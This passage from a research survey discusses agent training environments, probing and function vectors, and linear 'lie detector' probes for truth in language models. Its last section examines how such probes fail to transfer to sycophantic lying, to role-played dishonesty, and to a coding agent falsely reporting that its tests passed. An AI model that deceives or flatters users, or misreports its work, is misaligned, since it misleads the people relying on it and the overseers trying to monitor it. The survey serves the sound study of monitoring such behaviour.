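| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 41 points, but by only 3.4 in the other four. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 in the others. Across the two models, the score fell in 12 of the 40 transfers to a new environment.

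The largest gain in a new environment was on WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points. In Xi and colleagues' example, the original model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Both environments reward good searching, so this gain fits the coverage view.

The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which would be a familiar kind of shortcut. But the smaller model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

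Adding a second training environment could also lower a model's score on a third. A model trained on TextCraft alone scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23.0, below the score of the original model. The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. The number of environments, and any measure of which cases the data cover, would be the same for both orders.

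These results limit what developers can expect from training on a handful of environments. They don't contradict the gains from RLVE and *Agent-World*, which used hundreds. Nobody has tested whether training on several hundred worlds as different as WebShop and BabyAI would keep an agent from relying on the quirks of any one. After training on all five environments, one after another or mixed together, the agent did perform well in each, and it usually forgot little of what it had learned in earlier ones.

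### Environments aimed at weaknesses

A developer who has the budget for 100 more environments might do better to choose them to suit a particular agent. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing environments by adding a layer of software around them. In one ALFWorld chore, the agent has to put a clean mug on the desk. The layer can hide the mug in a drawer before the agent starts, cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add a second chore. The original program still checks whether the agent has succeeded, so the developer doesn't have to write and test a new one.

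An automated system chooses the changes. It analyses the agent's successes and failures at a task, identifies a weakness, such as repeating the same actions in a loop, and writes a change that targets that weakness. It then runs the agent again and keeps the change only if the task is still solvable and challenging.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs from real projects, an agent trained on these adapted environments kept improving as their number grew, while agents trained on equal numbers of original or newly generated environments levelled off. Across five benchmarks, scores on held-out tasks were up to 9.0 points higher with the adapted environments than with the originals. However, comparing equal numbers of environments leaves out the extra runs needed to diagnose the agent and check each change.

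In these experiments, the agent extracted skills from its experience and used them in later tasks, while the language model's weights stayed the same. The model's learned features therefore cannot have become more general, even though its scores rose. Huang and colleagues also found gains of up to 6.5 points when they changed the weights by reinforcement learning instead, so adapted environments can help with ordinary training too. In both cases, the held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks. The study is good evidence for choosing environments carefully, but weaker evidence about agents in unfamiliar environments.

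*Agent-World* includes a similar loop, in which one AI agent diagnoses another's failures and generates tasks to address them. One round raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on Postgres tasks from 29.5 to 36.3 per cent. There was no comparison model trained on an equal number of untargeted tasks, so some of that gain could come from the extra training rather than the targeting.

### Imitation or trial and error

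How far a skill transfers may also depend on whether the agent learns it by imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning, or by reinforcement learning, where it makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Xi and colleagues summarise earlier work that found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Imitation tends to over-specialise a model and erode its other abilities, while reinforcement learning preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. But reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of solutions a model tries.

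*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one experiment, models had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, and the value of the face cards changed between training and testing. Models trained with RL handled the new rule much better than those trained with SFT. The study also found that some SFT before RL was useful because it taught the model to produce answers in a stable format.

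The EnvFactory results are less one-sided. Xu and colleagues trained models by imitation, by reinforcement learning, and by both in sequence. The benchmarks in the table cover sequences of tool calls (BFCL), customer service (τ²-Bench), and deliveries, shops and travel bookings (VitaBench).

| Model size and training | BFCL, several turns | τ²-Bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, none | 33.5 | 25.3 | 7.7 |
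| 4 billion, imitation | 44.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 24.8 | 12.7 |
| 4 billion, both | 48.5 | 30.1 | 16.0 |
| 8 billion, none | 41.3 | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| 8 billion, imitation | 46.5 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 29.1 | 17.0 |
| 8 billion, both | 49.0 | 33.7 | 18.7 |

Imitation did better on the first two benchmarks, reinforcement learning did slightly better on the third, and the combination was best on every benchmark. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the team prepared 1,622 conversations for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. Still, imitation didn't fail on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools, which suggests that it doesn't always lead to memorising. Perhaps imitation generalises better when the examples come from 85 environments than when they all follow one rule, as in the card game. Nobody seems to have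 tested this by varying the number of environments and the training method together.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robotics researchers can most clearly separate the effect of training in more places from the effect of more practice, because they can count both. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, trained robots to imitate them, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects.

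In a power law, multiplying the number of places by a fixed factor always shrinks the remaining shortfall by the same proportion. For example, if quadrupling the places halved the shortfall, going from 8 to 32 places would cut it from 40 to 20 per cent, and going from 32 to 128 would cut it to 10 per cent. Each improvement therefore needs many more new places than the last, which resembles the shrinking gains in *Agent-World*.

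More demonstrations in the same place or with the same object made little difference beyond a certain number. Lin and colleagues used this finding to plan their data collection, and four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks, in new places with new objects. The robots learned one task at a time, so these results show that varying the places and objects helps, but not whether varying the tasks would.

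In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a more general system, a single model that uses camera images and instructions to control a mobile robot with two arms. The company trained it on about 400 hours of household work from around 100 homes, as well as images and text from the web and data from other kinds of robot. The robot could then carry out long chores, such as tidying a kitchen or bedroom, in homes outside the training data, though it still made mistakes.

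To measure the effect of variety, the company changed the number of locations in the last stage of training from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples the same. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, it approached that of a model trained on data from the test rooms, so training on those rooms directly would have added little. However, models trained on household data from all 104 locations without the other robot and web data did considerably worse, which shows that the robot needed more than a variety of homes.

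A later paper from researchers at the company, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), examined whether robots can learn from videos of people doing chores. Adding such videos helped little after narrow pretraining on robot data. After pretraining on many scenes, tasks and types of robot, adding them nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human videos covered. The researchers also found that the model's internal activity for human and robot data became more alike as pretraining became more diverse. They think this shared representation makes the transfer possible, but their evidence is a correlation, since they did not alter the representation to see whether the transfer would disappear.

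### From scores to representations

The human-video study is unusual in examining internal activity. The other studies of agents and robots mostly report scores, with some analysis of behaviour. Xi and colleagues, for example, had a language model read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the mistakes into eight types, such as guessing an answer or losing track of earlier steps. The system in *EnvHarness* deliberately treats the agent as a black box. A higher score in new environments could come from a general representation of the task, a larger collection of specialised habits, or training data that more closely resembles the test. The difference matters to developers because a collection of habits is more likely to fail when the rules change in a way that no training environment covered.

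Researchers could test whether more training environments make agents more general by using a set of simulated online shops. In every shop, the agent would have to keep track of one hidden fact, whether its payment has gone through. Shops would indicate this in different ways, such as a message, an error code or a change in the account balance. Copies of the same model would train on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 shops, with the same total number of attempts and amount of computation. Researchers would repeat the training for each number with several random selections of shops, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual selection. Half of the test shops would closely resemble training shops, and the other half would indicate whether the payment has gone through in a way that no training shop uses.

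Two additions would settle questions that existing studies leave open. Training some copies in a single shop, with more and more kinds of shopping request, would test the claim that a wider variety of tasks can't replace a wider variety of environments. Training others by imitation, in the same shops and from the same number of attempts, would allow a fair comparison with reinforcement learning.

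The researchers would then fit a linear probe to predict the payment's status from the model's activity, using data from some shops, and test it in shops of both kinds that the agent had never visited. They would also alter the activity that the probe uses. If the agent uses this information about the payment, its behaviour should change. For example, it might pay again when the altered activity indicates that the payment failed.

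If success in the unfamiliar shops rose with the number of training shops, and the probe and the alteration also began to work there, more environments would have produced a more general representation. If success rose only in shops closely related to the training shops, coverage would be the better explanation. The sceptics' case would be strongest if the agent succeeded in the unfamiliar shops but the alteration worked only in the shops where the researchers had fitted the probe, because the agent would then seem to represent the same fact differently from shop to shop. Researchers could run the same test on a robot in different kitchens, where the hidden fact would be whether the gripper is holding the cup.

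## How to check that a representation captures the task

The proposed experiment with online shops combines three checks, described here from weakest to strongest. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations shows only that the model gets the right answers. A probe that works across situations shows that the model encodes the right variable in a consistent form. A successful intervention shows that the model uses that variable. Language models often pass one of these checks and fail another.

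### Behaviour in held-out situations

To test behaviour, researchers choose a factor that can change while the task stays the same, such as wording, format, domain or how familiar parts are combined. They hold out some values of that factor from training and report the model's accuracy on each held-out value separately, since an average can hide a failure. A model that scores 95 per cent in nine formats and 5 per cent in a tenth still averages 86 per cent.

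The answer format alone can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether language models can find the scope of a negation, which is the words it affects, such as "enjoy the hotel" in "We did not enjoy the hotel". Each prompt contained ten examples and no instructions, with the answers in one of four formats. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and the newer Qwen3-4B.

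| Format of the answer | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out the affected words | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Repeat the sentence with brackets around them | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give only the last affected word | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| Mark each token as affected (1) or not (0) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last affected word is also the last word of the answer in the first format. Yet Qwen3-4B gave it correctly only 33 per cent of the time, while a simple heuristic scored 57 per cent. Whatever the model represents about scope evidently doesn't help it equally in every format.

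Such a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a general representation of scope, because marking every token also requires keeping count of the tokens. And if the affected words often run to the end of the sentence, many examples of the third format also fit the simpler rule of giving the sentence's last word.

A well-designed task can rule out some explanations of good behaviour in advance. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, showed models one of four nonsense words at a time. The model answered left or right and then saw how much money the answer had earned. From time to time, without warning, all the correct answers reversed. A model that has learned the answer for each word separately must then relearn them one at a time, whereas a model that represents the hidden rule needs only one mistake before it can answer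 correctly for words it hasn't seen since the reversal.

In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classified as showing inference, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at the reversal and rose to about 80 per cent on the next trial. But they classified sessions by whether accuracy on that next trial was above chance, so part of the rise comes from the selection. The number of qualifying sessions is more informative. It was lower for language models than for people, and among open models it rose with model size.

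A model may pass even a test like this by using a separate mechanism for each situation, as the sceptics suspect. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out whether it does.

### Reading a variable across situations

A linear probe that works on new examples from its own training situation shows only that the information is available in that situation. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives an example from brain decoding. A decoder that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs should work even on signals from the retina, as long as researchers test it on new measurements of the same pictures. To find out whether a brain region represents the categories, they have to test the decoder on pictures of different cats and dogs.

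Cross-situation probing changes the situation as well as the examples. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), a neuroscience study, researchers train a linear decoder to tell high value from low in one condition, for example only when the stimulus is on the left. They then test it on held-out trials from that condition and on trials from the other. The score on the other condition is called cross-condition generalisation performance.

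With three situations, the results form a three-by-three table. The accuracies below are invented for illustration, for a probe that predicts from a model's activity whether a customer wants a refund. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe trained on | Tested on emails | Tested on chats | Tested on phone transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 96% | 61% | 54% |
| Chats | 63% | 95% | 57% |
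| Phone transcripts | 52% | 55% | 94% |

The diagonal averages 95 per cent and the other cells average 57, so a probe's advantage over guessing falls from 45 points to 7 when the situation changes. Information about the customer's wish is present in all three situations, but each probe reads it in a way that hardly works in the other two. A developer who saw only the diagonal would miss this and conclude that the model represents the wish very well.

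*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) relates this kind of failure to geometry. If a probe learns to tell squares from circles when the shapes are red, its error rate on blue shapes is approximately

Φ(−α‖u‖/(2σ)).

Here ‖u‖ is the distance between the average activities for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue activity along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The abstraction score α is 1 if going from circle to square changes the activity in the same direction for both colours, and 0 if the two directions are at right angles.

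We can apply this to the invented table if we assume that the two classes are equally well separated in every situation. An error rate of 5 per cent on the diagonal, where α is 1, means ‖u‖/(2σ) is about 1.64. For the error rate to rise to 43 per cent, α must be about 0.11, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 84 degrees. The model would therefore be encoding the same wish along nearly perpendicular directions in emails, chats and phone transcripts.

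However, the problem may lie in the probe rather than the model. A probe is a classifier trained on narrow data, so it can learn a shortcut. If most emails asking for a refund have the word "refund" in the subject line, the probe may rely on the model's activity for that word and miss a more general signal. To check, researchers can train a probe on emails and chats together and test it on phone transcripts, then repeat this with each of the other situations left out. If accuracy rises to 90 per cent, the model has a shared direction that the narrow probes missed, but if it stays near 57 per cent, such a direction is unlikely. A probe can also fail because the model's activity as a whole has shifted between situations, which researchers can correct by subtracting each situation's average activity before testing.

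High scores away from the diagonal can also mislead, because all the situations may contain the same shortcut. For example, customers who want refunds may use angrier words in emails, chats and calls. Li and colleagues' probes identified tasks almost perfectly throughout the prompt, but the probes could have relied on vocabulary, since tasks such as translation and arithmetic use different words. The researchers repeated the test on tasks that share a vocabulary, and accuracy remained high.

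### How much the probe contributes

A probe may also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

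| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so we can learn little about ELMo from its score.

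Measuring selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control task, so the task may be trivial and quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked probing methods wrongly. A prompt-based method scored 74 per cent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective, although another test in the same study indicated the opposite. The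 paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, since the representation may help too. As an alternative, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels rather than by accuracy alone.

A poor result on a control task is therefore best treated as a warning about the probe. The warning matters most for the diagonal of the table, because memorising the emails helps a probe little on phone transcripts unless the same words have the same labels in both.

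Zeng and Wang applied cross-condition probing to their reversal task. They recorded the activity of open models just before each answer and tested whether a decoder for the hidden rule still worked when other features of the trial, such as the response or the reward, changed. The rule had a more consistent direction across these conditions in sessions with inference than in sessions without it. This was clearest in the middle and higher layers, while the lower layers already encoded which word the model was seeing.

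That is a correlation between geometry and behaviour, so Zeng and Wang also trained models with an added loss term that favours this geometry in the higher layers. The share of sessions with inference became 2.7 times as large. This is better evidence that the geometry matters, but training changes many weights at once and may have improved the models in other ways. A more direct test changes the model's activity without changing its weights.

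### Intervening on the task representation

Function vectors are the most common tool for this in language models. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extract them from attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They run the model on many prompts that contain examples of one task t, such as words paired with their antonyms, and average each head j's output at the last token to get ā_j.

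They then need to find the heads that matter. They shuffle the answers within the prompts so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, that head's effect is 0.15. They average these effects over many tasks and keep the set A of heads with the largest ones, which in GPT-J means 10 of 448. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for the task:

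v_t = Σ ā_j, for all heads j in A.

Finally, they add it to the model's activity z at one layer, about a third of the way through the network, while the model processes an unrelated prompt:

z ← z + v_t.

The intervention succeeds if the model performs the task on new inputs even though nothing in the prompt indicates what the task is. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and capital cities.

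| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so the vector recovered between just over half and nearly all of those correct answers. The choice of heads mattered, since adding a whole layer's average activity to GPT-J raised its accuracy without examples to only 9.5 per cent.

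The vectors also worked in prompts unlike those they came from. Across 20 other templates, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6 to 40 per cent. Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences. One sentence called for a synonym of a given word, but GPT-J completed it with an antonym 53 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent without the vector. The vector strongly influences behaviour, but here it overrode the meaning of the sentence, so an intervention can make a model do things that it would not do by itself.

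A convincing intervention should also be specific to the task. Yan and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on Markov chains. They moved the model's activity to a chosen mixture of task vectors and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the ones that mixture should give. The divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they swapped the vectors between tasks or rotated them, it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20, so a large disturbance in roughly the right part of the activity was not enough to bring the predictions as close.

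### When a powerful vector is not general

A vector can control a task and still contain much that is unrelated to that task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms and synonyms, from open-ended questions in English and in another language, and from multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

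They also built what they call concept vectors from the heads whose activity is most similar across prompts about the same concept, whatever the format. In each of four models, the top 20 heads for the two kinds of vector had at most 4 in common.

One experiment compared the vectors using prompts that mix two tasks, finding antonyms and translating into French. Given the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured a French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows which token gained the most probability when an antonym vector was added.

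| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector had the largest effect when the formats matched, but when they differed it also carried over the language or layout of its source. The concept vector produced the same answer whether or not the formats matched, but its effects were usually smaller, and it had almost none in prompts without examples. A researcher who looks only for the strongest effect on behaviour will therefore tend to find the function vector, which is less general.

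These results are compatible with the finding that function vectors worked on 20 templates, because those templates changed the labels and separators around the examples, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the type of question.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because the extraction method may be at fault. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained to learn regression from examples. These models lose accuracy when a prompt is longer than any in training. A vector that captures the task should restore that accuracy, but function vectors did not. The researchers then built vectors from a weighted sum of the heads in each layer, choosing the weights by gradient descent while keeping the model frozen. These vectors worked on both regression and language tasks. However, learning the weights raises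 the same concern as training a probe, since the optimisation might create an effect that the model doesn't normally rely on.

### One representation of a task or several

An instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") and a list of examples can specify the same task, so a general representation should be the same for both. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt on about 50 simple tasks. In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

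But the two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The 20 most important heads for each kind had 7 in common in the models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Both overlaps are still larger than we would expect by chance among the hundreds of heads in such models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples activate different, partly overlapping mechanisms.

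Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. Attention heads chosen for their role in following instructions were fairly useful for building vectors from examples, but heads chosen for their role in learning from examples were less useful for building vectors from instructions.

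This is evidence against a single task representation of the kind that function vectors can find. Davidson and colleagues can't rule out that their method missed a common representation, and the concept vectors show that one could exist. A detector built from examples to monitor which task a model is doing may fail when users give instructions instead.

Representations also change within a single prompt. Li and colleagues call transplantable task representations "just-in-time" because they appear at only a few tokens, mainly the colon before the answer. Vectors from this token worked better when the prompt contained more examples, so evidence about the task accumulates there.

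The transplanted vectors sometimes covered only part of a task. When the model had to do several things in a row, such as give an antonym and then a capital city, the vector from the colon often produced the first answer but not the rest. Information about the later parts appeared at the commas before those answers, but it was not enough to restore the answers fully. A transplant from one token can therefore fail even when the model represents the whole task across several tokens.

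This complicates the second half of the negation study, in which Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted function vectors and task vectors for two steps in understanding a negated sentence. Adding or inserting the vectors for finding the negating word restored 80 to 90 per cent of the answers the models got right with examples. The vectors for finding the scope of the negation restored 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model, format and method.

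They suggest that the models may not have learned the concept of scope, or that answers with many tokens may be hard to produce from one vector. The results from Li and colleagues make the second explanation plausible, but it can't be the only one, because the vectors also did poorly when the answer was just the last affected word. The models had answered all of these questions correctly when given examples, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed a difference between the two steps.

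### Recognising a task or learning it

Most of the tasks in these studies appear many times in the models' training data, since web text is full of antonyms, capitals and translations. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out. A readable vector that works when transplanted may therefore show only that the model has recognised a familiar task and selected a procedure it already had. The memorising circuit in the small transformers trained on Markov chains also contained a task vector.

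Yan and colleagues separated recognising from learning by removing parts of the model's activity. They trained small transformers on sequences, 90 per cent of which came from three common tasks and the rest from many rare ones. They then removed either the directions of the common tasks' vectors or a set of directions nearly perpendicular to these, found by optimising on data from rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal destroyed. A value of 100 per cent means the model gained nothing from the context, and a higher value means the context made its predictions worse.

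| Kind of task | Directions removed | Common training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Loaded dice | Perpendicular | 4% | 96% |
| Linear regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Linear regression | Perpendicular | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular | 2% | 100% |

Removing random directions instead had almost no effect on new tasks. In these models, the task vectors were essential for common training tasks but nearly irrelevant to new ones. Someone who tested only common tasks could read the task vectors and use them to steer the model, but still learn almost nothing about how it handles an unfamiliar task.

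Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models, using familiar word tasks and altered versions with an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. As the number of examples grew, the activity for familiar tasks moved towards the matching task vector. The activity for altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors in all but one model. This evidence is weaker because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and because the team did not intervene on the pretrained models.

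The lack of a task vector doesn't show that a model has failed to learn a task. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences with a hidden string of balanced brackets, and treated each string as a task. The model's loss was close to the best possible, but its activity never settled into one vector per task, because predicting the next bracket depends on the whole string so far.

### A procedure for a new model

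In the example of the customer who may want a refund, a researcher with access to the model's activity could combine the checks as follows.

1. Define the task, the variable it depends on and the most likely shortcuts. Collect at least three situations that differ in one named factor, and include cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as an angry customer who doesn't want a refund.
2. Measure accuracy in each situation separately and compare it with a simple heuristic. Vary the format of the answer as well as the format of the question.
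3. Train a linear probe in each situation, at several layers and tokens, and test it in all the others. Then train probes on all but one situation and test them on the one left out.
4. Repeat the probing with random labels, and again with cases that use the same vocabulary for both answers. Discard any probe that does nearly as well on random labels.
5. Extract a vector for the variable in one situation and add it in another. The model should treat the customer as wanting a refund, and a random vector of the same length should not have this effect.
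6. Remove the direction and check that the model gets worse at this task in every situation, while its other abilities stay intact.
7. Repeat the behavioural test and the interventions with an invented rule that is unlikely to be in the training data, such as a made-up returns policy described only through examples. If the vectors for familiar policies have no influence here, they probably serve to recognise those policies.

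A model that passes all seven steps has a representation that works across the chosen situations, and it uses that representation in each of them. The model may still fail when something changes that nobody thought to vary, such as the customer's language. The procedure also doesn't show whether the model can easily build on what it knows, which would need a separate test like the one with totals in base 9.

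If a model fails the later steps, it might represent the variable differently in each situation, or it might use a single representation spread over several tokens and layers, which a linear probe or one added vector would miss. Further failures with other tokens, layers and extraction methods make the second explanation less likely but can't exclude it. Outsiders can complete only the behavioural tests on most commercial models, because the other tests require access to the model's internal activity.

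## Truth in language models as a test of the checks

A false answer from a language model can look just like a true one, so developers would like a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Researchers have trained many linear probes for this purpose. How widely such a probe works depends on how the model represents truth. If the model uses one representation for every subject and situation, a probe trained on simple facts should also detect when a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed. If the model has many local representations, a probe built on one of them will fail in situations outside its training data, and its scores may not reveal the failure. Published studies support both possibilities, despite using similar methods.

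### Scoring a lie detector

These studies usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Reversing the sign of every score would give about 0.22. An AUROC near 0 therefore indicates a useful signal with the wrong sign, whereas one near 0.5 indicates no useful signal.

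AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it flags an answer. If every score rose by 10 in a new domain, the AUROC would stay the same, but the detector would flag every honest answer.

### Transfer between question-answering tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions. Performance dropped sharply in most other transfers, especially those involving the biology and arithmetic datasets. Training a probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh did not solve the problem, and a more complex probe, in which a gate chose between 16 small networks, did not solve it either.

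The drop would matter in practice. With the usual threshold, probes trained on other tasks accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold more cautiously cut the average to 9 per cent, but the probes then accepted only 24 per cent of correct answers.

These probes predict mistakes, which is not quite the same as detecting what the model represents as false. A model that makes an error in a long calculation may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. Some of the failures may therefore reflect differences between kinds of mistake.

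### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used clearly true or false statements covering five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about Frodo) and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, but barely beat chance on two new kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

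One was sycophantic lying. The team asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user with impressive qualifications had suggested an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. But a model that defers to an apparent expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer rather than lied. Llama switched to the user's answer more often when it was less confident, which fits that reading. The team tried to exclude such cases by keeping only those where the original answer was confident, or only those where it was correct, and got similar results either way.

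For the other kind of lie, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the dataset counts true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28, well below chance. The reversed labels may partly explain this. A probe that had learned to call literally true statements lies would rank ordinary truths and falsehoods the wrong way round. Reversing this probe's sign would give an AUROC of about 0.72. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on ordinary truths should then have scored well below 0.5 on the reversed data, but they scored about 0.55.

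A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions, which probes trained on a single domain fail to find. They propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones to ones that work in only a few domains or in one.

### How both results can hold

Success after joint training is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it seems. Suppose a model encodes truth along one axis for geography and along another for arithmetic:

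| Statement | Activity |
|---|---|
| False, geography | (1, 0) |
| True, geography | (−1, 0) |
| False, arithmetic | (0, 1) |
| True, arithmetic | (0, −1) |

A probe trained on geography has weights (1, 0). It gives every arithmetic statement a score of 0, so its AUROC on arithmetic is 0.5. A probe trained on both subjects can use the weights (1, 1), which give every false statement a score of 1 and every true one a score of −1. This probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly in both subjects, even though the model represents truth separately in each. If the model used a third axis for biology, the joint probe would fail on biology statements.

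Distinguishing such a patchwork from a shared representation requires testing the probe on a domain left out of the joint training. The joint probe for Llama was trained on both difficult kinds of lie, so its success on them could come from either. When Azizian and colleagues left a task out of training, their probes did badly on it. They also found that one probe trained on all seven tasks worked about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, as it would in the example.

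The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Ying and colleagues call a direction general if truth can be read from it in every domain, and the weights (1, 1) meet that standard. They acknowledge that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones.

The claim that truth directions are orthogonal should also be treated with caution, because it rests on cosine similarity, which ignores how much the activity varies along each direction. Suppose the activity has a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But their scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the activity hardly varies along the second axis. In Llama, some probes transferred almost perfectly even though their cosine similarity was near zero.

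Cosine similarity predicted transfer far better when each direction was weighted by how much the test activity varies along it, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.56 for the ordinary version. This close fit is partly expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe must also be accurate.

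### A perfect score from one template

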